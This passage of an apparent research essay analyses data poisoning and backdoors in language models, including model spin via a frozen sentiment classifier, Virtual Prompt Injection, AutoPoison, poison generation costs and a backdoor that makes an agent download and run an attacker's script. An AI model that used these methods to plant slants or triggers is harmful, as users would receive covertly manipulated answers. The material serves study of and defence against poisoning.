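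Changing the name in existing text ought to work when the text stands alone and contains little detail. Wallace and colleagues wrote their hostile statements about the iPhone themselves, but most complaints about another phone would probably have worked as well with the name changed. A review that calls a bicycle comfortable, well made and good value could be about almost any bicycle. For this kind of output, the claim that a new name has no training data is too strong.

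Renaming works less well as the text becomes more specific. A review of another bicycle may give its weight, price, battery range or maker's history, and most of these would be wrong for the Velbrook. The attacker can choose vaguer reviews or reviews of very similar products, but vague praise teaches a model little about how to answer a detailed question. How much the errors matter depends on the attacker's goal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that propaganda has to be plausible in its context but needn't be true. A wrong battery range matters more to a company that expects customers to compare the chatbot's answer with the bicycle in the shop than to someone who only wants to spread a good impression.

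Renaming works less well for tasks where each output has to match an input, such as summarisation. The attacker could search a dataset of articles and summaries, keep the pairs with favourable summaries, and swap in the new name. This would produce coherent, favourable summaries for any name without anyone having to write them. But most of the selected articles would be favourable too, and an honest summariser would also summarise them favourably. The pairs therefore wouldn't show the model how to respond to an unfavourable article, such as a report of faulty brakes.

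Some of the slant might still spread to bad news. In Wan and colleagues' experiment with correctly labelled texts, James Bond appeared only in training texts that really were positive, yet the model misclassified more than half of the negative texts that mentioned him. A summariser trained on texts that mention the Velbrook only in good news might also start to soften the bad. However, Wan and colleagues measured this in classification, where the model can ignore most of a text and still give the attacker's answer. A summariser has to take its content from the article, so the name has less influence on the result. They also chose texts that seemed negative despite their positive labels. The equivalent here would be articles with summaries more cheerful than the articles themselves, and a dataset of careful summaries shouldn't contain many.

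The most useful training pair for the Velbrook's maker is a critical article with a favourable summary. Changing the name in existing text can't produce that pair, so a person or a program has to write the summary.

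## The circularity of generating poisoned outputs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov thought that for a new name it would have to be a person. Their argument takes up only a few sentences, but it has five steps:

1. To install a backdoor through data alone, an attacker needs inputs that contain the trigger, each paired with an output that serves the attacker's aim.
2. For a new name, no such pairs exist.
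3. People can write the outputs, but the attack needs a large amount of varied, well-written text, which is expensive.
4. A program can write them only if it can already produce outputs that serve the aim.
5. A program that can do this is what the attack was supposed to create.

They conclude that generating the outputs automatically is circular. The first version of their paper calls poisoning "less feasible", rather than impossible, for rare or non-existent triggers, then moves on to attackers who control the training. The second version repeats that a program can't write the outputs, but a few pages later describes a program writing tens of thousands of them. Separating the steps that are matters of logic from those that depended on the software of 2021 helps explain how both can be true.

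### Which steps depend on the technology

Almost by definition, a program must be able to write favourable summaries before it can supply them. If a name is new, no pairs exist for it, except any that an attacker can make by changing the names in old text. The claim that an attacker needs pairs assumes that models must see a behaviour demonstrated to learn it. The cost of writing the pairs by hand depends on wages and on how many examples the model needs.

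The claim that the attacker must already have what the attack is meant to create is harder to classify, because it depends on what the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two main uses for a spun model. In a platform attack, the attacker runs the model and posts its slanted summaries on social media. The claim holds for this attacker, who has no reason to poison anything if they already have a program that writes such summaries. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker wants somebody else's summariser to produce the slant for its own users. If the Velbrook's maker had its own program that wrote flattering summaries, nobody else's summaries would change. The maker could use the program in the attack but would still have to carry out the attack.

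The tool can also be much worse than the model it helps to corrupt. It doesn't need a trigger, because the attacker chooses which articles to give it and can let it write a flattering summary of every one. It can be slow, and it can fail on half the articles, because the attacker can throw the failures away, whereas a backdoored summariser has to succeed in front of a user. So for a supply-chain attacker, the argument depends on whether the available technology could generate slanted text even poorly.

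In 2021, a language model could partly do the work of generating poisoned outputs. CSET reported in May of that year that GPT-3 could rewrite news articles to fit a chosen slant "reasonably well" with little human help, though it called its study small. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), the researchers gave GPT-3 five Associated Press articles and told it to rewrite them to be strongly for or against something. The results read as less authentic than the originals. This task is close to writing a favourable summary of a critical article, so the missing generator arguably existed two months before the first version of the circularity argument. But GPT-3 was not open to the public, and CSET had special access.

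Anyone could use the weaker methods already published for steering smaller models. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a tiny classifier, for example one that recognised positive sentiment, to an unchanged text generator. As the generator wrote each word, the classifier's score nudged the generator's internal state towards text that would score higher. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Inference Time Style Control for Summarization*, did much the same with a summariser, without retraining it or needing summaries in the target style. Their summariser came from the family that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov later attacked.

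It didn't work well for political slant. Cao and Wang produced a left-leaning and a right-leaning headline for each of 80 news paragraphs and asked people whether the two took different stances. The raters saw a difference in 42.5% of the pairs, compared with 60.8% for headlines by human journalists. When they saw one, they identified the stances correctly only 53.9% of the time, which is little better than guessing. An attacker could have filtered such output, but much of what passed the filter would have had too faint a slant for a model to learn from. So it was roughly true that most attackers in 2021 had no good generator available, but only because of the state of the technology.

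### Training against a classifier

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided the need for written outputs by training the summariser against a sentiment classifier, which requires control of the training. The two models are hard to connect during training because the summariser produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position in the summary, while the classifier takes actual tokens as input. Giving the classifier the most likely token at each position stops the training from working. Training relies on calculating how a slight change to each of the model's internal numbers would change the loss. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the same token most likely, so the classifier's score doesn't change, and the calculation gives no direction in which to adjust the summariser.

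Their solution was to pass on a blend of tokens. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov averaged the classifier's embeddings, weighting each by the probability that the summariser gave to its token, and called the result a pseudo-word:

$$\phi(\theta(x)) = \phi\left(\sigma(\theta(x)) \times W_{emb}^{\phi}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the summariser, $\sigma$ turns its raw scores into probabilities, $W_{emb}^{\phi}$ is the classifier's table of embeddings, and $\phi$ is the rest of the classifier. Suppose the summariser is describing the Velbrook recall and has reached "the company responded". It gives "slowly" a probability of 0.7 and "promptly" 0.3. The classifier then receives a point three-tenths of the way from the embedding of "slowly" to that of "promptly". If the probability of "promptly" rises to 0.31, the point moves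 a little and so does the classifier's score, and that change determines which way training adjusts the summariser. The summariser can still choose any word that suits the article, but words that get a better score from the classifier become more likely.

The classifier stays frozen, so only the summariser changes. If both could change, the easiest way to reduce the loss might be for the classifier to label everything positive.

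*Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017) had already trained a generator by passing the output of classifiers back through similarly softened words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tied the method to a trigger and used large ready-made models. This works best when the generator and the classifier divide text into the same tokens. Their summariser and sentiment classifier shared a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. Their German-to-English translator shared only 23,283 of its 58,101 tokens with the classifier, and some content was lost between the two, which is another reason that spin reduced accuracy more in translation.

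### The four parts of the loss

The classifier's score is one ingredient of the training formula given earlier. Each of its four terms rewards something different:

| Term | Weight | What the summariser must do to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| $L_t^{x,y}$ | $\alpha$ | Summarise ordinary articles much as people did |
| $L_{meta}^{x^*,z}$ | $1-\alpha$ | Write positive summaries when the trigger is present |
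| $L_t^{x^*,\tilde{y}}$ | $\alpha/c$ | Stay close to the name-swapped human summary when the trigger is present |
| $L_{meta}^{x,\bar{z}}$ | $(1-\alpha)/c$ | Write negative summaries when the trigger is absent |

The term that rewards negative summaries offsets any positive spin that spreads to articles without the trigger, since the attacker wants those articles to get ordinary summaries. An algorithm chose $\alpha$ during training to balance the main task against the spin, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov set $c$ by hand.

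They tried several values of $c$, including one that switched off both of the weaker terms. In that run, 99.5% of summaries of articles with the trigger counted as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, fell from about 42 to 1.8. The summariser had learned to produce text that the classifier rated as positive and had stopped summarising. Summaries of ordinary articles hardly changed, which suggests that the counterweight had little effect and that removing the link to the swapped summaries caused the drop.

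With the counterweight at full strength ($c = 1$), only 21.7% of summaries of ordinary articles were positive, about half the normal share, and the trigger only brought the share back up to 43.1%. Anyone comparing the model with a normal one would have noticed that its summaries of ordinary articles were less positive. The final setting was a weaker counterweight, with $c = 4$.

### How well the spin worked

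For the main experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a summariser with 140 million parameters on 204,045 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The trigger was the word "Bolshevik". As noted earlier, with the trigger, positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% and ROUGE-1 fell by 1.5 points to 40.2. Without the trigger, 40.3% of summaries were positive and ROUGE-1 was 41.9, so the model behaved almost exactly like the original. Negative spin raised the share of negative summaries by 14.8 points to 73.6%.

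The results varied much more on other collections of text. For short chat dialogues, the share of positive summaries rose from 52.3% to 75.8%. For a large collection from 38 news publishers, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, although ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7 points. The original model's summaries of patents were already 83.6% positive, and spinning raised this to 91.7% with the trigger but cut it to 44.3% without. The counterweight probably caused the drop. A developer who checked the tone of ordinary patent summaries would see at once that something was wrong.

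These percentages also overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier was used to train the model and to score its outputs. They give the share of outputs that satisfied one classifier, and a human reader might disagree with it. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied the same training to a model that continues a piece of text, the share of outputs classified as positive rose from 48.3% to 94.4%. One of the passages they print, about an escaped lion, uses "fantastic" three times in four sentences. In another experiment, the classifier checked whether a summary supported the idea of "success", and the share that passed rose from 14.6% to 43.4%. The model's summary of the lion story passed by including the word, beginning "A success story for a lion which escaped". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge in the paper's first version that some summaries were just strings of positive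 words unrelated to the article.

A human reader might easily see through summaries like these, but crude summaries matter less to an attacker who only needs training examples, as long as enough of the others are usable.

### The spun model as the missing generator

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then used the spun summariser to write the poisoned outputs that they had said a program couldn't write. They put the trigger into all 204,045 training articles and had the model summarise each one. They kept a summary only if it scored at least 30 on ROUGE-1 against the human-written one and the classifier rated it more likely positive than not. This left 79,960 summaries, or 39%. They added these, with their articles, to the original dataset and trained a fresh copy of the summariser on the enlarged set in the ordinary way, without the classifier.

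The fresh model wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles with the trigger, compared with 41.2% for a model trained on clean data. About half of the spun model's gain had passed to the fresh model through text alone. The fresh model's ROUGE-1 was 40.6, slightly better than the spun model's. On articles without the trigger, the share of positive summaries rose by only about two points.

They compared this with two attacks in which the victim further trains a tampered model. When they spun a general-purpose model and then trained it to summarise, 47.6% of the summaries were positive. When they spun a finished summariser and then trained it further on clean data, the figure was 44.8%, which is hardly above normal. Poisoned data therefore worked better than either tampered model, even though the paper had introduced data poisoning as the attack that faced a major obstacle. One plausible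 reason is that the clean training in the other two attacks came after the spin and weakened it, while the poisoned examples were present throughout training.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's filter for selecting the 79,960 summaries checked that each summary was favourable but not that the article was critical, so it also let through accurate summaries of good news. On the test articles, 41.2% of summaries were positive before the attack and 65.3% after it. If the same proportions held among the selected summaries, the attack would have turned only about 30,000 of them positive, and the other 50,000 would be ordinary good news with the trigger added. Part of the fresh model's slant could therefore have come from training on so much good news that contained the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could have measured this effect by training another model only on good news with the trigger, but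 they didn't.

They also didn't test whether fewer examples would do. The 79,960 generated pairs made up 28% of the enlarged training set, and their number was set by how many summaries passed the filter. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40% with only 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of a chatbot's fine-tuning data. That attack used a much larger model and targeted open-ended answers, so the number may not carry over to summaries. Still, it suggests that an attacker would need far fewer than 79,960.

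More recent work suggests that a slant needn't weaken as it passes from one model to the next. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". They added 25 poisoned examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data so that its summaries of product reviews would promote an invented brand. The teacher mentioned the brand in 69.4% of such summaries and the student in 76.9%. Chaudhari and colleagues call this amplification, but each figure is an average over three runs, and the runs varied by more than the gap between the two averages, so it is safer to say that the slant didn't weaken. The student learned only from the teacher's answers, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's fresh model also saw 204,045 honest summaries,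 which may be why more of the slant survived. The brand appears in the output and not the input, so the attack has no trigger word and isn't direct evidence about backdoors tied to a name.

### What it costs to get started

The spun model and its generated dataset show the flaw in the circularity argument. The attacker needs a generator before the poisoning can begin, but can build one without poisoned examples. In this case, a classifier and a set of ordinary summaries were enough. The classifier was trained to recognize positive text on Yelp reviews, which are unrelated to news or the trigger.

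This worked because it is often easier to judge an output than to produce one. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which studies how language models can improve themselves, calls this difference the generation-verification gap. Where checking is easier than generating, the generator can still learn from the checker's verdicts. Nobody had written praise of the trigger, but many people had written reviews with star ratings, which were enough to train a judge.

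This method requires the attacker to control a training process, but it can be the attacker's own, run in private on public data. The victim only has to train on the resulting text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that one experiment took 22 hours on a single RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card.

Writing the same number of summaries by hand would take far longer. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers in a pilot study needed about 12 to 15 minutes to summarise one news article. At that rate, 79,960 summaries would take 16,000 to 20,000 hours, or eight to ten years of full-time work. The professionals in *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) took 15 to 20 minutes per article from the same BBC collection. Both groups were writing honest summaries, and making a brake recall sound like good news might take longer. But the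 difference is this large only if the attack needs tens of thousands of examples. Fifty-two summaries at 15 minutes each would take 13 hours, less than the 22 hours of computing, although a person's hours cost more.

Attackers no longer have to train a generator. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) used GPT-3.5, a commercial model that follows written instructions, to write poisoned responses cheaply. The two inventors of the circularity argument have since done something similar for a different attack, described in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which both co-wrote. The attack needed answers that fitted a picture and a user's question but also carried a chosen slant, such as a political leaning. The researchers asked versions of GPT-4 to write the answers and used other models to check that at least 80% of each batch had the slant.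 In 2021, the two inventors had said that an attacker would have to write this kind of text by hand.

The attacker therefore has to overcome the circularity only once. In 2021 this took a day of computing, and the trained model could then write an example for every article the attacker had. Targeting a new name doesn't require training another model, because the attacker can swap the name into existing articles and summaries. But the attacker does need some way of recognising a good output. A classifier trained on restaurant reviews can detect whether a summary sounds cheerful, but not whether it plays down the Velbrook's faulty brakes while staying believable. For an aim that specific, the attacker in 2021 would still have needed people to read the summaries.

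## Writing poisoned outputs by hand or with an instruction-following model

A person can also write the poisoned outputs, which isn't much work if the attack needs only a few dozen. For thousands, an attacker needs a program, and since 2023 researchers have mostly used language models that follow written instructions.

### Writing by hand

Wallace and colleagues wrote their poisoned sentences by hand in 2020, the year before Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published their argument. They used 50 sentences for each trigger phrase, and the attack worked on every test sentence. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst. Each poisoned sentence was short, so a set of 50 may have taken only an hour or two to write.

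Wallace and colleagues added 100 hostile statements about the iPhone to a language model's training set of about 50,000 Reddit comments, so the poison was about 0.2% of the data. The attack required at least 50 of these statements. They then read 100 of the model's continuations to judge their tone, so measuring the attack may have taken as long as writing the poison.

Wallace and colleagues used a program to change words in their hand-written sentences until none of them mentioned the trigger, so that nobody could find the poison by searching for it. The altered sentences still worked, but less well. Fifty of them gave a success rate of 49% for the James Bond title, and 150 made nearly 20% of the language model's continuations negative. In the translation attack, they reached 150 altered examples without having to write 150, by including the same ones several times, and the model then made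 the desired mistake more than 40% of the time.

These texts were easy to write because most of them were single sentences that didn't have to match an input. Only the translations did, and for those the writers just put the wrong drink or burger into an otherwise ordinary sentence. A favourable summary of a critical article takes longer to write.

### Asking a model for slanted answers

With an instruction-following model, the attacker can describe the slant once and apply the description to any number of inputs. Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 how little writing this leaves. They call their method Virtual Prompt Injection. The attacker chooses a kind of question as the trigger, such as any question about Joe Biden, and an extra instruction $p$ that asks for a slanted answer. In their experiments, ChatGPT wrote the questions $t_1, \dots, t_n$. A "teacher" model $M^*$, OpenAI's text-davinci-003,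 then answered each question with $p$ attached. Before training, Yan and colleagues removed $p$ and kept only the question and the answer:

$$D_{\text{VPI}} = \{(t_i,\; M^*(t_i \oplus p))\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining the two pieces of text. These pairs match ordinary questions with slanted answers, so a model trained on them learns to answer such questions as if $p$ had been added to them. Yan and colleagues note that $M^*$ could also be a group of human writers.

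Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced some of these examples with poisoned ones and asked the trained model 200 new questions about Biden. Replacing 52 examples made 40% of the answers negative, and replacing half as many made 26% negative. The effect levelled off at about 520 examples, and doubling that number did not increase it.

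They also trained a model on text about the trigger without the slant, a check that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had left out. When Alpaca's training data included the same questions about Biden with ordinary answers, only 0.5% of its answers were negative. The slanted answers, rather than the extra material about Biden, had therefore caused the change.

### What remains of the circularity

The attacker no longer has to build a generator but still needs an existing one that can do the task. The table shows how closely the victim model came to resemble the generator in Yan and colleagues' results. It gives the percentage of negative answers on three topics, with 520 poisoned examples for each.

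| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Clean Alpaca, openly told to be negative | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Poisoned Alpaca, given only the question | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| Teacher, openly told to be negative | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

The poisoned model gave negative answers about as often as the teacher did when told to. Clean Alpaca gave them much less often when told to, so it would have been a poor choice for writing the poisoned outputs. The poisoned model also picked up the teacher's faults. Slanting the answers about Biden lowered GPT-4's rating of their quality by 2.1 points out of 10 for the teacher, and poisoning lowered it by 2.0 for Alpaca.

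The experiment doesn't show that the teacher's slant limits how slanted the victim can become. Yan and colleagues think the effect levelled off because of the test questions. Some asked for a plain fact and others asked about Biden's achievements, and such questions are hard to answer negatively without answering badly. A better teacher would have had the same trouble. An attacker could also discard the teacher's neutral answers, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discarded summaries that weren't positive, and train the victim on a more slanted set than the teacher normally produces.

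In another experiment, the teacher model produced the poisoned outputs reliably, but the victim didn't learn the behavior well. Yan and colleagues wanted the victim to add a harmless line of code to every Python program it wrote. The teacher did this 95.7% of the time when asked, but the poisoned Alpaca did it only 39.6% of the time. They suggest this was because the test problems had a different format from the training examples, the line could appear anywhere in the program, and it had nothing to do with the task.

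Alpaca may also have been unusually easy to poison with slanted answers, because its ordinary training examples and the poisoned answers both came from text-davinci-003 and so had the same style. Yan and colleagues tried one other kind of model, GPT-3.5, which they poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned version answered questions about Biden negatively 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the clean version.

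This kind of attack still works on newer models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing defences. For one group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote questions about Elon Musk and hostile answers to them, which gave a pool of 592 poisoned examples. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the most successful version of each, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative about him. On prompts about other things, the rate was 3% for one model and zero for the rest.

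Hughes and colleagues also tested a backdoor meant to make a model hostile about any subject when a certain short word appeared in the prompt. A language model wrote these poisoned outputs too. The backdoor worked between 71% and 85% of the time in four of the models, but only 5% and 8% of the time in the other two, one of which was the largest. They found no clear pattern in which models resisted which backdoors. An attacker with many well-written poisoned examples could still fail, and might not find out until the victim had finished training.

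### How good the generator has to be

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, also from 2023, describes a similar method called AutoPoison. It also adds a request to a question, sends both to a model, and then deletes the request. The main difference is that AutoPoison uses ordinary questions on every subject, so the changed behaviour isn't tied to a trigger. In one experiment, the aim was to make a model mention McDonald's in its answers. In the other, it was to make the model refuse harmless questions with a plausible reason.

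The paper compares poison written by GPT-3.5 with the simplest hand-made kind, in which the attacker writes one phrase or refusal and a program inserts it everywhere. For brand mentions, the hand-made method inserted the same few words at a random place in each clean answer, which often broke the sentence. The original answers had a perplexity of 3.90, compared with 4.86 for the GPT-3.5 answers and 7.38 for the ones with inserted words. Perplexity is a standard measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, and lower means more fluent. Models trained on the GPT-3.5 answers also mentioned the brand more often than models trained on the hand-made ones.

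The hand-made refusals also failed. As the share of poisoned examples rose, the victim models gave fewer refusals with a specific reason, because the stock message didn't contain one. GPT-3.5 had written a different reason for each question, and the models trained on its refusals gave new reasons for questions they had never seen. A person could have written those reasons by hand, but it would have taken much more work, because the experiments used up to 5,200 poisoned examples.

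The brand attack worked about as well when Llama-2-chat-13B, an open model, wrote the poison instead of GPT-3.5. This comparison covers only one victim model at one poison rate. Mentioning a brand is also an easy task, and a weaker generator might do worse at a harder one, such as summarising a damaging article favourably. The paper warns that the quality of the poison depends on the model that writes it, and that some responses won't do what the attacker asked.

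When Yan and colleagues tested AutoPoison, they gave the same teacher model the same request for negativity about Biden, but attached it to random questions. Only 10.5% of the victim model's answers about Biden were negative, compared with 44.5% when the request was attached to questions about him. An attacker who wants to tie a backdoor to a name therefore needs inputs that contain the name, as well as a model that can write the outputs. Such inputs are now fairly easy to get too, since a model can write them, as ChatGPT did for Yan and colleagues. A model could write a critical article about the Velbrook and then a favourable summary of that article, a pair that changing names in old material couldn't provide.

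### Refusals

The generator also has to comply with the request. A model is unlikely to refuse to describe a bicycle favourably, since this looks like ordinary advertising work. Refusals matter more when the subject is objectionable. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used two teacher models to produce training data that would make other models favour a chosen person, country or religion. This worked in nearly all the combinations they tried, but GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin. They suggest that it may have refused to play an admirer of Stalin despite its instructions.

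That is some protection, but only if every capable model refuses. The other teacher was Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and an attacker can privately run any of many such models. Text from Gemma 3 also changed the preferences of GPT-4.1, so a generator doesn't have to be as capable as the model it poisons. However, all of the fine-tuning data in those experiments was poisoned, which is a much easier setting for an attacker than one with a few dozen poisoned examples among thousands.

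If no available model will behave in the desired way on request, the attacker can train one that does. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which deals with the dilution effect described earlier, gives an example. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3-8B, to seek power whenever a prompt contained the name Michael, then used its responses to poison other models. This is almost exactly the circularity that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described, since the teacher already had the backdoor that the poison was supposed to create.

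The indirect method was possible, but it wasted a lot of generated text. The poisoned examples were sequences of numbers in a fixed format, and only 23% of the teacher's responses to prompts with the name Michael passed the format checks, compared with 77% of its other responses and 54% of the original Qwen3-8B's. The researchers therefore needed more than four attempts, on average, for each usable example.

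### Unfamiliar products

A generator trained before the Velbrook existed has no training data about it. This hardly matters for summaries, because the article contains everything the generator needs. It matters more for open questions, such as how far the Velbrook goes on one charge, where the generator would have to avoid answering or make up a number.

The attacker can give the generator any facts it lacks. Hughes and colleagues gave Claude a list of biographical facts and alternative names for Musk, although it must already have known a great deal about him. The Velbrook's maker could likewise supply its specifications, but a competitor who wanted to poison training data before the launch would have to rely on rumours. Sometimes the generator needs only a name, as when AutoPoison's generator inserted a fictional brand into its answers.

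Timing is a harder problem to fix than lack of knowledge. The poison has to be in the data before the victim model is trained, and the developer may finish collecting data months before anybody reviews the bicycle, so the attacker must guess what people will ask and what critics will say. A generator can produce hundreds of guesses about brakes, batteries and prices, and some will probably be close. But if the actual scandal is about something nobody anticipated, such as the treatment of the factory's workers, the attack works only if the victim model extends the slant to a subject the poison didn't cover.

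### Tasks beyond the generator

For some aims, an attacker may find no suitable generator at any price. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and they leave open whether an attacker could as durably plant behaviour that adapts to each case, such as a coding model that hides a different weakness in every program it edits. To make poison for that backdoor, the attacker would need hundreds of programs, each with a weakness that suits the program and that a reviewer would miss. A capable model might be able to write them, or a skilled programmer might at great expense. If neither can, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's objection applies fully.

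An attacker also has to recognise a successful output, and instruction-following models can do more here than the sentiment classifier of 2021. Hughes and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a written description of what they were looking for and used it to check whether an answer was negative about Musk rather than about something else. The Velbrook's maker could ask a model whether a summary mentions the brakes but makes them seem unimportant. Models might be unreliable at recognising hidden weaknesses in code, since a well-hidden weakness would be hard for a model to find.

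### What generated text costs

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues at New York University added false medical articles to the training data of language models. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes them as saying that 2,000 articles, with about a million tokens in total, cost $5 to generate. They produced 150,000 articles in 24 hours. TechSpot quotes their estimate that attacking a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100. Both figures come to about a quarter of a cent per article or less.

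The 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation raised the amount of harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) call the process cheap and technically simple in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. But the team behind the attack had to get around an AI system's guardrails, according to NYU Langone, where one of the researchers works as a neurosurgeon.

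The attack had no trigger, and each article stood alone, so the price is only a rough guide to the cost of slanted summaries. Summarising an article costs extra because the generator has to read it, but a one-sentence summary is much shorter than the study's average article of 500 tokens. Failed attempts also raise the cost. Each usable output would cost about 0.6 cents if the attacker kept only 39% of them, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did, or about 1.1 cents at the 23% kept in *Homeopathic Learning*. Generation would be cheap even if the true cost were ten times higher.

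### How long the same work would take a person

Five minutes per output seems a reasonable estimate for a person writing short slanted answers, though it would be quick for careful summaries, which took the freelance writers mentioned earlier 12 to 15 minutes each. The table shows the result of this estimate for the sizes of several attacks, alongside a model's price of a quarter of a cent.

| Outputs | Source of the number | By hand | By model |
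|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Yan and colleagues' attack on answers about Biden | 4 hours | $0.13 |
| 250 | Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor | 21 hours | $0.63 |
| 592 | Hughes and colleagues' pool of examples about Musk | 49 hours | $1.48 |
| 79,960 | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's generated summaries | 6,700 hours | $200 |
| 500,000 | Hu and colleagues' documents at their usual poison rate | 42,000 hours | $1,250 |

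Some of these attacks didn't need anyone to write slanted text. A program assembled the gibberish documents. Hu and colleagues' backdoor always produces the same command, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a different document around it each time. The table shows only what attacks of these sizes would cost if every example needed its own output.

The generator saves an afternoon of work for 52 outputs and more than three years of full-time work for 79,960. An attacker without a generator could have written the 52 by hand, even in 2021. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's objection about labour therefore depended on the number of examples as much as on the lack of a generator. They might have needed more than 52, but writing them by hand would have become impractical only at a much larger number. At $20 an hour, 1,000 outputs would cost less than $1,700.

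Poisoned conversations take longer to write. Xia, Shang and Zhang's most ambitious attack uses 15 replies per dialogue, and writing 250 dialogues of that length would take about 310 hours.

An attacker who puts poison on the web must also allow for the pages that never reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker might have to place text on 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. If every page needed its own text, writing by hand would take between 8,300 and 83,000 hours, while a model could do it for between $250 and $2,500. The attacker could avoid most of that work by reusing the same 250 texts, but a developer who removes duplicates would then remove most of the poison too. An attacker who can contribute directly to fine-tuning data doesn't lose documents this way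 and may not need a model to write them.

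## Stating a rule instead of demonstrating the output

Most of the attacks described so far use demonstrations. A poisoned example shows the trigger followed by the output the attacker wants, so the attacker has to write that output. An attacker could instead state the link between the trigger and the output as a fact, without writing the output itself. For the Velbrook, a demonstration would be an article about the faulty brakes with a favourable summary attached, while a stated rule would be a sentence in ordinary prose claiming that AI summarisers describe the Velbrook favourably.

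If a model acted on such a sentence, nobody would have to write any favourable summaries. The victim model can already summarise and sound positive, so it would only have to learn when to do both. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's circularity would also no longer be a problem, because the model under attack would write the summaries itself.

### Hu and colleagues' comparison

Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of poison in experiments on agents that operate a computer. Both kinds linked the trigger to one fixed command, which downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The demonstrations were transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The stated rules appeared in documents that looked like ordinary technical documents and presented the link as established practice.

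They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. They trained three models for each combination of size, trigger and kind of poison. The table gives the average share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

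| Parameters | Natural trigger, stated rule | Natural trigger, demonstration | Planted trigger, stated rule | Planted trigger, demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes weak backdoors look stronger, but the strongest one here was effective even on a single attempt. With stated rules and the natural trigger, the largest model produced the command on 50.9% of single attempts, compared with 1.8% for the planted trigger. The best result for demonstrations, 3.2% in the table, corresponds to about one command per thousand attempts.

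Part of the gap between the two triggers may come from the test prompts. The prompts with the natural trigger asked the agent to set up a machine, which could plausibly involve downloading an installation script. The prompts with the planted trigger asked for unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that involved downloading or installing. An agent that is already likely to run some installation script is easier to train to run the attacker's. The poison was still responsible in both cases, because models trained without it never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts.

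Larger models were more vulnerable to stated rules, even though every model was trained on the same amount of poison. But results varied widely across the three runs of each experiment. For the natural trigger, the model with 1.7 billion parameters scored from 24.4% to 83.5%, while the largest scored from 87.9% to 96.7%. For the planted trigger, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap, so the trend is less certain. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this.

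The backdoor worked more often after clean fine-tuning. The largest model produced the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the natural trigger straight after pretraining, and on 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The two later stages hardly changed the rate. Hu and colleagues explain the increase by saying that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which they tested it.

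### Lower poison rates

The attack nearly disappeared with less poison. Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents for the largest model, using stated rules and the planted trigger. With the full set of about 500,000 documents, the finished agent produced the command on 20.0% of prompts. The rate fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. They attribute the higher rate at 2,500 to chance, since each of these two figures comes from a single run. Even the 1.4% amounts to only about one command in 1,400 attempts.

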